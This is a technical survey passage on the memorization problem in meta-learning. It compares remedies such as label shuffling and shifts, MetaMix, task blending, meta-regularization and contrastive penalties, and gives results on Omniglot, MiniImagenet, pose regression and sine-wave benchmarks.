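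Suppose the network has stored the poses of all fifty training objects, and the shift in this episode is 90 degrees. Every prediction on the support set is then 90 degrees too low. In MAML, gradient steps can correct this by raising a single constant, the last layer's bias. In a CNP, the encoder can subtract the stored angle from each support label and average the differences to get 90, which the decoder adds to the stored angle of the query. Both learners now depend on their support sets, but they still store all fifty poses.

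*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* argues that label shifts teach the starting weights little, because learning the constant is as easy as changing a bias. On the pose task, though, changing a bias may be the adaptation a new object requires. If the network measures the object's angles from a consistent but wrong zero, all its answers are off by the same amount, and training on shifted tasks has taught it to correct such an error. The objection is stronger when new tasks differ from the old ones by more than a constant.

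A learner can also rely on stored answers when the class numbers are shuffled. A network can learn to recognise all 64 training classes of MiniImagenet and use the support set only to look up which number each class has in the current task. This is task identification, and it works for new classes only as far as the network's features happen to distinguish them. The entropy that shuffling adds sets the minimum information the learner must take from the support set, but it doesn't determine what the learner does with the rest.

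### Exclusivity and variety

Full shuffling gives each picture different labels in different tasks, which makes the tasks mutually exclusive, and it also puts the classes into many more combinations. Rajendran and colleagues separated these two effects by training with three versions of each dataset. In the first, the classes stayed in fixed groups with fixed labels. In the second, the groups stayed the same but the labels within each group changed. In the third, every task drew its classes and their labels at random.

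On MiniImagenet, the first version has at most 12 tasks, the second about 1,440 and the third about 915 million, counting each way of numbering the classes as a separate task. All results below use one support example per class. Guessing scores 50% on D'Claw, which has two classes per task, and 20% on the other tests, which have five.

| Dataset and learner | Fixed groups, fixed numbers | Fixed groups, shuffled numbers | Full shuffling |
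|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| MiniImagenet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| MiniImagenet, prototypical network | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| MiniImagenet, matching network | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

For MAML on MiniImagenet, shuffling the label numbers within fixed groups accounts for 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained, and the greater variety of groups accounts for the other 3.3. Variety seems to do little unless the tasks are also mutually exclusive, since MAML reached only 26.3% in Yin and colleagues' fixed-label experiment despite its 343,000 class combinations. That experiment used a different split of the dataset, however.

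Remedies have almost no room to improve results on Omniglot. Rajendran and colleagues stopped training each run at its best validation score, and suggest that with enough training data a learner can generalise even when the tasks would let it memorize. The size of the risk from fixed labels therefore depends on the dataset, and an engineer will learn little about a remedy by testing it on five-way Omniglot.

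Rajendran and colleagues collected the D'Claw dataset to check that the effect also appeared outside the established benchmarks. A robot claw holds one of ten objects, and the learner must tell from a photograph whether the object is correctly oriented for its task. Each object has 35 photographs in the correct orientation and 35 in incorrect ones. MAML gained 10.6 points from full shuffling, again mostly from the changing numbers. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because each test used only two objects and the scores are averages over three divisions of the data.

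The results for the prototypical and matching networks have a different explanation. A prototypical network averages its features for the support pictures of each class and gives the query the label of the nearest average. A matching network compares the query with the support pictures directly. For both, renumbering the classes only renumbers the answers, so their scores in the first two columns are identical. These networks cannot store class numbers, so the 4.7 and 6.0 points they gained from full shuffling must come from variety. Their lower scores with fixed groups are therefore due to learner overfitting, although Rajendran and colleagues present them as evidence that the memorization problem extends beyond MAML.

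### Random shifts on sine waves and poses

For a regression test, Rajendran and colleagues divided the range from −5 to 5 into ten separate intervals and gave each its own sine wave. The position of a query identifies its wave, so a single curve can fit all ten. Adding a random amount between −1 and 1 to all the labels in a task prevented this. MAML trained with these shifts adapted better and faster to new waves than plain MAML or an ordinary network trained on all the waves together, though plain MAML still learned the new waves to some extent.

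Without weight decay, label shifts reduced MAML's mean squared error on new objects in the pose task from 3.74 to 2.34, averaged over five runs. With weight decay, the error fell only from 5.39 to 4.99. Rajendran and colleagues attribute the high baseline error of 5.39 to underfitting from too much weight decay, which label shifts can't fix.

When the researchers drew these shifts evenly from a continuous range, the gap between training and test error narrowed, but the training error rose and the models underfitted. They suspect that so much noise made the gradients too erratic for the network, batch size and learning rate they had inherited. They therefore drew the shifts from four values, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, apparently as fractions of a full turn. This lowered both training and test error.

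They also varied the number of possible shifts. Plain MAML did best with two shifts, and Yin and colleagues' version with random weights did best with four. Beyond that, every method got worse. By the theorem, two and four shifts add 1 and 2 bits of entropy, well below the 6.6 bits of uncertainty about a new object's angle. More entropy gives a stronger guarantee that the learner must use its support set, but it also makes the tasks harder to learn, so the amount needs tuning on validation tasks.

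*What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?* (2022) likewise found that task augmentation led to underfitting unless the researchers tailored its design. The paper argues that earlier results were misleading because of a poorly chosen loss function and training sets that were too small, and it finds that CNPs outperform MAML on most of its tasks without fine-tuning. So MAML's improvement from shifts on fifty objects is no reason to prefer it for this kind of problem.

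The improvement has also been smaller in other studies, and shifts seem to help most when the baseline is weak. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* repeated the comparison with a plain MAML that already scored 2.41, and shifts reduced this to 2.15. A third study, *Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation* (Yao, Zhang and Finn, 2021), reported 2.38 without label augmentation and 2.30 with it. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons.

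### Mixing examples and mixing tasks

#### MetaMix and Channel Shuffle

*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* sets two criteria for a useful augmentation. The augmentation should make predictions depend more on the support set, and the altered queries should carry information about the starting weights that the original queries lack. Label shifts meet the first criterion but not the second, because the random shift is unrelated to the weights.

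The second criterion is questionable as a guide. Randomly cropping or flipping a picture would fail it too, since anything computed from the old data and random numbers adds no information in this sense. Yet when Rajendran and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier without random crops and flips, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 69%.

The paper's own method, MetaMix, meets the second criterion by bringing the support set into the outer loop. After the inner loop has adapted the network, MetaMix blends support examples with queries from the same task and measures the error on the blends:

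$$x^{\text{mix}}=\lambda x_s+(1-\lambda)x_q,\qquad y^{\text{mix}}=\lambda y_s+(1-\lambda)y_q.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is random, and the blending can happen in a hidden layer instead of at the input. With $\lambda=0.3$, a support label of 40 degrees and a query label of 65 give a target of 57.5. In classification, a second method, Channel Shuffle, replaces some of each class's features with those of another class. It makes the same replacement in the support set and the queries, so a dog may have a few cat features throughout one task and a few horse features in the next.

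The argument that MetaMix prevents memorization is weakest in the case that matters most, when the network has memorized its tasks. The paper shows that MetaMix increases the dependence on the support set by an amount equal to the unadapted network's uncertainty about the support labels, and assumes that this uncertainty is rarely zero. In a network that has memorized its tasks, it is close to zero.

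The experiments are more encouraging, though they may measure something else. The paper tested drug-activity prediction on 4,276 assays with ANIL, a version of MAML that adapts only the last layer. Averaged over four divisions of the assays, the squared correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.27 for ANIL, 0.29 with label shifts and 0.32 with MetaMix. The shifts' small gain is consistent with the objection that they teach the learner only to correct a constant.

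In image classification with fixed labels, the two methods together raised MAML's accuracy from 87.4% to 92.1% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, and from 32.9% to 39.3% on 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet. Most of the Omniglot gain probably comes from reduced learner overfitting, because a baseline of 87.4% evidently adapts well already, whereas MAML scored only 7.8% in Yin and colleagues' version of the test. On MiniImagenet, 39.3% is below the 46.0% that Rajendran and colleagues reached by shuffling the labels, though the set-ups differ. Shuffling takes almost no effort, so it is the first thing to try where labels are arbitrary.

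#### Blending two tasks

Yao and colleagues blend whole tasks. If labels mean the same thing across tasks, as in the pose task, they blend the features and labels of two tasks in the same proportion, in both the support set and the queries. If the label numbers are arbitrary, they instead pair classes from the two tasks and give each pair a new number. For example, a task with dogs, cats and horses and another with cars, ships and planes might produce a task with dog–ship, cat–plane and horse–car classes.

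Blending does not make tasks mutually exclusive. A network with enough capacity could in principle still predict the answer from a blended input alone, but it would have to store far more than fifty poses. The method mainly adds variety, and it helped even where the labels were already shuffled. With only 12 training classes of MiniImagenet, it raised MAML's 1-shot accuracy from 38.3% to 41.6%.

*Set-based Meta-Interpolation for Few-Task Meta-Learning* (2022) replaces the fixed blending formula with a neural network, optimized so that a learner trained on the blended tasks does well on validation tasks. It reports gains on images, text, molecules and sounds with a prototypical network as the learner. Because a prototypical network cannot store class numbers, these gains also come from reducing learner overfitting.

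### Does the effect of shuffling last?

*Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* calls mutual exclusivity "effective but short-lived", meaning that its effect doesn't last through the inner loop. The paper tracks MAML's accuracy over five gradient steps on photographs of bird species. With fixed labels, the network was 28% accurate before adapting, compared with 20% for guessing. With shuffled labels, its accuracy started near chance, jumped after one step and then hardly changed. The paper concludes that one step is enough to recover the memorized answers, which then hinder further adaptation.

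The curve fits this explanation, because a network that recognises the training species only needs to find out which number each one has. But the curve would look the same for a learner that had become good at adapting, since MAML trains for adaptation in very few steps. We can't distinguish the two from accuracy on the training species. Comparing the same curves on new species could help, because recognising the training species would be much less useful there.

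The paper's method removes some of the network's weights before the inner loop. It scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the query error, which estimates how much the stored knowledge depends on that weight. It then deletes the highest-scoring weights, adapts the rest to the support set, and adds the resulting outer gradient to the ordinary one. The method doesn't change the labels, so engineers can use it where shuffling them makes no sense.

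With a ten-layer network, this raised accuracy on 5-way 1-shot bird tasks from 68.1% to 72.1%, compared with 70.4% for MetaMix. On MiniImagenet, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 54.7%. Using three pruned copies of the network per task more than tripled the time per training step, but a lighter version took about as long as ordinary training and kept most of the gain.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies the same principle to other arbitrary features of the data. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) provides records from which a model can learn to tune the settings of other programs. To reduce overfitting, it puts the settings in up to 20 different orders for each task, without changing the labels. A problem with four numerical settings and two categorical ones has $4!\times 2!=48$ possible orders, since the numerical settings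 always come first. A model trained on several orders can't rely on the third setting always being the learning rate.

*Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) randomly renames the variables in logic problems while training a network to guide a solver. Without renaming, the training loss kept falling while the validation loss rose. Renaming raised the win rate on test problems from 28% to 64%, though the training loss was slightly higher. This is ordinary learning without support sets, but the network trained without renaming similarly relied on names that mean nothing in a new problem.

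*Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) shuffles labels for a different purpose. It renumbers the classes of one task in two ways and trains the network to recognise the results as two views of the same task, distinct from other tasks in the batch. The aim is for the task's representation not to depend on the numbering, whereas in meta-augmentation the learner has to work the numbering out.

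### Where changing the labels costs knowledge

Some labels mean the same thing in every task, and a learner should remember what they mean. Yao and colleagues tested this situation on three classification datasets as well as the pose task. RainbowMNIST contains handwritten digits in different colours, sizes and rotations. Each combination is a task, but the digits keep the same labels in every task. In NCI and Metabolism, the learner predicts whether a chemical compound has a certain property. The table gives the mean squared error for poses, where lower is better, and accuracy for the classification datasets.

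| MAML with | Pose | RainbowMNIST | NCI | Metabolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 2.38 | 57.3% | 77.1% | 57.2% |
| Label augmentation | 2.30 | 55.6% | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| MetaMix | 2.06 | 64.6% | 76.9% | 58.6% |
| Task blending | 1.98 | 65.9% | 79.1% | 60.3% |

Label augmentation made MAML slightly worse on all three classification datasets. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but a loss is expected because the labels in these datasets have stable meanings. If training keeps changing which label stands for the digit 3, the learner must infer the labels from one example of each digit, even though the test uses labels it could have memorized. Task blending keeps the meaning of the labels and did best throughout.

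The loss is larger when the support set is too small to restore what the shuffling removed, as in the prescription example. These experiments did not try the compromise of altering the labels in only some episodes. Swapping two classes in a quarter of the tasks leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the numbering, and the learner can still treat the usual numbering as more likely.

Yin and colleagues object that making tasks mutually exclusive puts a considerable burden on the designer, who may have to shuffle labels or leave information about the goal out of the input. Pan and colleagues add that mutual exclusivity is often hard to guarantee. Both groups propose changing the training objective instead.

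A designer can first ask how tasks will differ in use, and randomise only those differences. For example, some people rate generously and others harshly, so moving all of one user's star ratings up or down by the same amount imitates a real difference between users, as long as the results stay on the scale. Shuffling the ratings so that five stars might mean terrible would train the model to handle a difference that real users don't show.

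## Limiting what the weights can store

When labels have fixed meanings, as in the prescription example, a designer can change the training objective instead of the data. Yin and colleagues proposed meta-regularization, which penalises the information that the unadapted part of the network can store or pass on. A prediction can draw on the query, the weights and the support set, so penalising information from the first two encourages use of the third.

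A more direct method would reward the learner for high $I(\hat{y}^*;\mathcal{D}\mid x^*,\theta)$, which measures how much its predictions depend on the support set. But computing this means averaging the network's prediction for each query over every support set it might have received, which is impractical. Meta-regularization therefore works indirectly, by adding noise either to the network's encoding of the query or to some of the weights.

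### A noisy bottleneck on the query

In the first form, an encoder turns the query $x^*$ into a short code $z^*$, and the rest of the network receives only this code and whatever it has learned from the support set. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the network draws the number from the corresponding normal distribution. With more noise, the code carries less information about the query.

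The query and the support set come from the same task, so they are statistically related. For fixed weights, the query can therefore be linked to the prediction in two ways, through the code or through the support set. Once we know both of these, the query tells us nothing more about the prediction, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(\hat{y}^*;\mathcal{D}\mid z^*) = I(\hat{y}^*;x^*\mid z^*)+I(\hat{y}^*;\mathcal{D}\mid x^*,z^*)\;\ge\; I(\hat{y}^*;x^*\mid z^*).$$

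Any link between query and prediction that the code doesn't explain must run through the support set. Expanding the right-hand side and dropping a term that can't be negative gives

$$I(\hat{y}^*;\mathcal{D}\mid z^*)\;\ge\; I(x^*;\hat{y}^*)-I(x^*;z^*).$$

The first term on the right is large when the predictions vary with the query. Yin and colleagues leave this term to the ordinary training loss, since accurate predictions have to depend on the query. The second term is the information that passes through the code. Computing it requires the overall distribution of codes, which nobody knows, so they substitute a standard normal distribution $r$. This can only overstate the information:

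$$I(x^*;z^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z^*\mid x^*)\,\|\,r(z^*)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right measures how far the code's distribution is from $r$, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ contributes

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

Pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, costs nothing. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs 2.3 nats. The training objective adds this cost to the usual loss, multiplied by a strength $\beta$:

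$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac1K\sum_{(x^*,y^*)\in\mathcal{D}_i^*}\Big[-\log q(y^*\mid z^*,\phi_i,\theta)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,\|\,r(z^*)\big)\Big].$$

This form can fail because the code can carry the answer. In the pose task, the encoder can recognise the chair, recall its canonical pose, work out the angle and pass on only that. An angle accurate to one part in a hundred takes 6.6 bits, or 4.6 nats, so with $\beta=0.001$ it adds less than 0.005 to the loss. The code then contains everything about the query that the prediction does, so the difference on the right-hand side of the lower bound is zero and the bound gives no protection.

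The penalty also does not favour adaptation. A learner that compares two views still has to pass on the query object's orientation, which takes about as many bits as the finished answer. In the pose task, the bottleneck led to adaptation at some learning rates and memorization at others.

### A penalty on the weights

The second form limits the information in the weights. Yin and colleagues give each penalised weight a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation, and draw its value afresh during training. The quantity to limit is the information these weights hold about the training tasks' labels and support sets, once the queries are known. It satisfies

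$$I(y^*_{1:N},\mathcal{D}_{1:N};\theta\mid x^*_{1:N})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta\mid\mathcal{M})\,\|\,r(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is all the meta-training data. The exact value would compare the trained weights with the weights we would expect from knowing the queries alone. Since that second distribution is unknown, a standard normal again takes its place, and again this can only raise the total.

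Their fuller argument splits the meta-training loss into five terms. Four of them add to the loss. The fifth, which is the information that the weights hold about the training data beyond the general rules behind it, reduces it. Without a penalty, training can therefore lower the loss by memorizing more. The regularized objective is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac1K\sum_{(x^*,y^*)\in\mathcal{D}_i^*}-\log q(y^*\mid x^*,\phi_i,\theta,\tilde\theta)\;+\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta_\mu,\theta_\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

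averaged over random draws of $\theta$. Here $\theta$ stands only for the penalised weights, with means $\theta_\mu$ and standard deviations $\theta_\sigma$, and $\tilde\theta$ stands for the rest.

Yin and colleagues expect this form to resist the shortcut because the answer is short but the function that computes it is complex. In the pose task, storing fifty poses takes at least 330 bits, or about 230 nats, and the KL divergence can't be lower than the information stored. With $\beta=0.001$, that adds at least 0.23 to the loss, compared with 0.005 for passing one answer through the bottleneck. The weight penalty also grows with every object the network memorizes, whereas the penalty for passing on an answer is the same whether the network has stored five poses or five thousand.

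### One training step

The method penalises only the early layers of the network, which process an input before any adaptation:

| | Penalised weights, $\theta$ | Unpenalised weights, $\tilde\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | The layers from the image to an intermediate representation | The later layers, which the inner loop adapts |
| CNP | The image encoder, which processes support and query images alike | The network that combines encoded images with labels, and the decoder |

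On the pose task, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw ten tasks, each with 15 support images and 15 queries.
2. Draw the penalised weights as $\theta=\theta_\mu+\theta_\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fresh standard normal noise. Written this way, the means and standard deviations can both receive gradients.
3. Encode the support and query images with these weights.
4. Adapt to each task. MAML takes five gradient steps of size 0.01 on $\tilde\theta$, using the encoded support images and their labels. The CNP joins each encoded image, a list of 20 numbers, to its label and condenses the support set into a summary of 200 numbers.
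5. Predict the query labels from the encoded queries, using MAML's adapted weights or the CNP's summary.
6. Change $\tilde\theta$ to reduce the query error. Change $\theta_\mu$ and $\theta_\sigma$ to reduce the query error plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

At meta-test, the learner draws $\theta$ several times and averages the predictions. This version of MAML also differs from the original in that the inner loop no longer adapts the early layers.

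The weights that aren't penalized could still memorize the training tasks. A CNP's decoder receives the encoded query, so if the encoding revealed which object was in the picture, the decoder could store the canonical poses in its own unpenalized weights. MAML's later layers could do the same. The penalty prevents this only if it stops the encoder from passing on enough information to tell the training objects apart. It evidently did so in the fixed-label classification experiments, where the regularized models' accuracy before adaptation was at chance.

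On tasks that allow memorization, penalising the information in the task summary could make the problem worse, because it would discourage the learner from using the support set. Several Bayesian meta-learners, including the latent neural process, apply this kind of penalty. Yin and colleagues describe their method as the opposite, because it penalises information in the inputs and the shared weights so that the summary has to carry more information.

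### Sine waves with coded heights

The simplest test is the sine-wave problem in which a code in the input reveals the task. The training waves have 20 evenly spaced amplitudes between 0.1 and 4, and the code is 20 inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. The learner also receives a position between −5 and 5 and must predict the wave's height there. The test waves come with random codes, so only their support points reveal the amplitude.

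The table gives Yin and colleagues' mean squared errors on the test waves, averaged over five runs.

| Learner and support points | No penalty | Bottleneck | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, 5 points | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MAML, 10 points | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| CNP, 5 points | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| CNP, 10 points | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both penalties cut the CNP's error to about a tenth of its original value and MAML's by half or more. The bottleneck worked as well as the weight penalty, so networks don't always learn to bypass it.

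The first layer had 100 units, with 100 weights on the position and 2,000 on the amplitude code. In both learners, the weight penalty pushed those 2,000 weights close to zero, which removed the leak.

An engineer who knew about this leak could delete the 20 inputs, and both plain learners solve the problem easily without them. The pose task is a harder test because the picture that identifies the object also shows which way it is facing.

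### Results on the pose task

On the pose task, Yin and colleagues compared the weight penalty with weight decay and with Bayes-by-Backprop, which puts the same kind of normal distribution and KL penalty on all the weights. The last column shows the mean squared error converted to a root-mean-square angle.

| Learner | Mean squared error (standard deviation) | Error in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| CNP | 8.48 (0.12) | 105 |
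| CNP with Bayes-by-Backprop | 7.73 (0.82) | 100 |
| CNP with weight decay | 6.86 (0.27) | 94 |
| CNP with meta-regularization | 2.89 (0.18) | 61 |
| MAML | 5.39 (1.31) | 84 |
| MAML with meta-regularization | 2.26 (0.09) | 54 |

Bayes-by-Backprop applies a very similar penalty to every weight, which also restricts the layers that process the support set, and its error stays close to 8.3, the error of a constant guess. Applying the penalty only to the image encoder reduces the error by two thirds, so the benefit comes mostly from the choice of which weights to penalize.

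Weight decay makes weights smaller but adds no noise, so a small weight can still store a number as exactly as a large one. Meta-regularization adds noise to the weights, so a weight needs a small standard deviation or a large mean to store anything reliably, and either one raises the KL divergence.

Meta-regularization also made MAML more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 1.31 to 0.09. An error of 54 degrees is still large for a learner with 15 labelled views of the object. Part of this error may come from how the labels are scaled. Angles of 1 and 359 degrees are almost the same direction, but their labels are about 0.03 and 9.97. If the learner confused such angles on one query in a hundred, the mean squared error would rise by about 1.

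### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Yin and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from $10^{-6}$ to 1 on the pose task, increasing it tenfold each time, and chose the value that performed best on validation tasks. The learners memorized and did badly on new objects when $\beta$ was small, and their weights couldn't hold enough information to do the task at all when it was large. Both MAML and the CNP adapted well at intermediate values.

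A rough calculation shows why a middle range of $\beta$ exists. Suppose each nat of useful information in the weights adds one nat to the KL divergence. A nat about one object's canonical pose can reduce the loss on that object's queries by at most one nat, which lowers the average loss over fifty objects by at most 0.02. Storing it is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is below 0.02. A nat that helps with every object, such as how shading changes as things turn, can reduce the average loss by a full nat, so storing it is worthwhile for any $\beta$ below 1. Values between 0.02 and 1 therefore discourage the network from storing facts about single tasks but still let it learn what the tasks have in common.

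The same reasoning applies to the prescription system, where knowing which drug treats which infection helps with every patient, but one patient's allergy matters only for that patient.

Real networks use the KL divergence far less efficiently, so the useful values of $\beta$ are much lower and depend on the size of the network. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.8 nats to the KL divergence. With 100,000 such weights the total is about 180,000 nats, and even $\beta=10^{-5}$ adds 1.8 to the loss. An engineer can't copy $\beta$ from a published experiment if the network is larger, or if the code averages the KL divergence over weights instead of summing it.

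Two measurements help to show whether to raise or lower $\beta$. If MAML's accuracy on the training tasks is high before the update, or a CNP's answers on them stay the same when the support set is swapped, $\beta$ is probably too small. If the error on the training tasks stays high after adaptation, $\beta$ is probably too large, although a poor learning rate can have the same effect.

A small penalty seems to do little harm when memorization is not a problem. On standard 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, where the labels change from task to task, Yin and colleagues found that small values of $\beta$ gave slightly better results than plain MAML.

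### What the generalization bound guarantees

Yin and colleagues also support the weight penalty with a PAC-Bayes bound. Theorems of this type limit the error on unseen data by the training error plus a complexity term, which grows as the learned distribution over weights moves away from one fixed in advance. For $N$ training tasks with $K$ queries each, and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

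$$\text{error on new tasks}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(N-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\ln\tfrac{N(K+1)}{\delta}}.$$

The pose task has 50 training tasks and 15 queries per episode. With $\delta=0.05$, the first factor is $0.189+0.101=0.290$ and the logarithm is $\ln 16{,}000\approx 9.68$. Even if the weights had learned nothing, so that the KL divergence was zero, the complexity term would be $0.290\times\sqrt{9.68}\approx 0.90$. The bound would then guarantee only that the error on new tasks is at most 0.90 above the training error, when the largest possible error is 1.

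The bound guarantees nothing once the KL divergence reaches 2.2 nats. A single weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 exceeds that. More tasks would tighten the bound only slowly, because the part that depends on the number of queries per task stays the same. With 5,000 tasks of 15 queries each, the complexity term is still 0.75 at zero KL divergence.

To get from this bound to their objective, Yin and colleagues replace the second square root with a straight-line approximation, which turns the KL divergence into an ordinary penalty with

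$$\beta=\frac{\sqrt{1/2(K-1)}+\sqrt{1/2(N-1)}}{2\sqrt{\ln(N(K+1)/\delta)}}\approx 0.047.$$

The approximation is good only while the KL divergence is small compared with 9.68 nats. For the network with 100,000 noisy weights, this $\beta$ would add more than 8,000 to the loss. The theorem also assumes that the penalised distribution covers everything the learner carries over from the training tasks, but the practical algorithm also learns $\tilde\theta$ from those tasks, without a penalty. So the bound gives a reason to add a complexity penalty to the training error, but only the experiments can support the paper's conclusion that the penalty improves performance on new tasks.

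### The weight-decay challenge

The MAML experiment has a weak baseline. Rajendran and colleagues reduced plain MAML's error to 3.74 by removing its weight decay. Compared with that result, meta-regularization reduced the error by about 1.5 instead of 3.1. The smaller figure still depends on meta-regularization's reported error of 2.26, which they struggled to reproduce.

Weight decay helped both the CNP and an ordinary network fine-tuned on each new object, so its effect on MAML needs explaining. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* argues that weight decay limits how flexibly a network can adapt in the inner loop. This limit would not apply to a CNP, which adapts without inner-loop gradient steps. The explanation is plausible, but the pose experiments don't test it directly.

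Rajendran and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effect of limiting a network's capacity is generally hard to predict. They point out that networks with far more weights than they need often generalise better than smaller ones. Their best pose model used random label shifts and drew its weights at random, but with $\beta=0$, which removes the KL term from the objective. Training could then shrink the noise until it no longer limited what the weights could store. The information penalty was apparently unnecessary once the shifts had made the tasks mutually exclusive.

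That result depends on changing the labels, so it provides little evidence about cases where they can't change. Rajendran and colleagues also tested the two remedies together on the CNP, using a grid of shift sizes and penalty strengths, and found that their benefits were complementary. When they increased the number of possible shifts, MAML underfitted less with the random weights than without them.

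Later baselines raise more doubt about MAML. Plain MAML scored about 2.4 in the studies of MetaMix and task blending, so an improvement to 2.26 is small. Yao and colleagues also found that blending tasks beat meta-regularization on all four of their datasets with stable labels, including the pose task.

The CNP result is stronger evidence for the method, because weight decay did not cause the plain CNP's failure. An engineer whose CNP memorizes and whose labels are fixed has good reason to try the method. With MAML, the first step is to check the weight decay.

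### Pushing tasks apart

Pan and colleagues start from a symptom of memorization instead of its information content. When MAML memorizes, its weights barely move in the inner loop, so the adapted weights $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ for two tasks are nearly identical. Their regulariser rewards distance between them, relative to how different the tasks are:

$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda\left[\eta-\frac{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert}{\text{distance between the encoded tasks}}\right].$$

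During each outer update, the method samples four pairs of tasks from the batch and averages this penalty over them. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, it raised MAML's accuracy on new characters from 22.5% to 58.4%. The other settings tested gave between 24.2% and 41.9%, and the standard deviations ranged from 14 to 25 points.

This variation is hard to interpret because $\eta$ is a constant added to the loss in the published formula, so it has no effect on the gradients. Yet at the same $\lambda$, changing $\eta$ from 1 to 3 reduced accuracy from 58.4% to 37.3%. Either the code differs from the formula or much of the difference between settings is noise.

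Pan and colleagues also tested an amortised learner, a recurrent network that reads the support set one example at a time and produces a task summary. They tried rewarding a larger distance between summaries, rewarding a larger ratio of that distance to the distance between the encoded tasks, and penalising departures of that ratio from a target $\eta$.

| Training | 5-way accuracy | 10-way accuracy |
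|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, no penalty | 23% | 11% |
| Fixed labels, distance | 41% | 12% |
| Fixed labels, ratio | 45% | 10.6% |
| Fixed labels, target ratio | 59% | 26% |
| Shuffled labels, no penalty | 45% | 32% |

With a target ratio, five-way accuracy was 59%, higher even than with shuffled labels. But the researchers searched for the $\eta$ that gave the highest test accuracy, and the test set had only 23 characters, so this figure is probably optimistic. Ten-way accuracy rose from 12.8% with a target ratio of 2 to 26% with a ratio of 4. In a preliminary pose experiment, MAML's error fell by 0.63 square radians.

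The main weakness of this approach is that a large distance between tasks' summaries or adapted weights does not guarantee that the predictions depend on the task data. A recurrent network could produce very different summaries for different tasks while its later layers did not use them, and MAML's weights could move apart in directions that hardly affect the predictions. A support swap would show whether either had happened.

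Distance between tasks can also come from chance differences between their support sets. *Learning to Learn with Contrastive Meta-Objective* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adapting the learner to different subsets of the same task and training it to produce similar results for those subsets and dissimilar results for different tasks. The results compared are the adapted weights for MAML, the task-specific parameters for amortised learners, and the output for a fixed dummy query for a transformer that learns in context.

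On standard 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet, the extra term raised MAML's accuracy from 48.8% to 56.3% and that of an amortised learner called Simple CNAPS from 53.1% to 55.7%. With it, transformers trained on linear regression reached their previous best error with about five fewer examples. The term roughly doubled MAML's memory use but added about 10% to training time. When its weight was too large, it overwhelmed the original objective and the model collapsed. Wu and colleagues didn't test tasks with fixed labels. The term doesn't involve the query predictions, so a learner could satisfy it by recognising the training tasks.

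Two earlier methods constrain adaptation instead. *Towards Understanding Generalization in Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) penalises the angles between different tasks' inner-loop updates to make them point in more similar directions. This raised MAML's accuracy from 94.05% to 95.38% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) adds an inner-loop term that keeps the adapted weights close to the starting weights, so that the starting weights still matter after many steps. Keeping updates small or similar can be sensible when the tasks already force the learner to adapt, but otherwise it rewards weights that hardly change during adaptation, as happens when MAML memorizes.

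### Different penalties for the two loops

Meta-regularization spares the weights that adapt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Meta-learning with Inverted Regularization at Inner-level*, go further and reverse the penalty in the inner loop. For a penalty on the squared size of the weights $w$, the inner step becomes

$$w'=w-\alpha\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)+\delta w\big)=(1-\alpha\delta)\,w-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(w).$$

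A positive $\delta$ is ordinary weight decay and shrinks the weights. Wang and colleagues make it negative, so that each inner step enlarges them, and use an ordinary penalty in the outer loop. The idea is to handicap adaptation during training so that the outer loop has to find better starting weights. At meta-test, they remove the handicap. They compared the combinations on MiniImagenet with five classes:

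| Inner penalty | Outer penalty | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49.6% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary | None | 49.3% | 64.8% |
| Inverted | None | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| None | Ordinary | 49.9% | 66.5% |
| Inverted | Ordinary | 50.3% | 68.2% |

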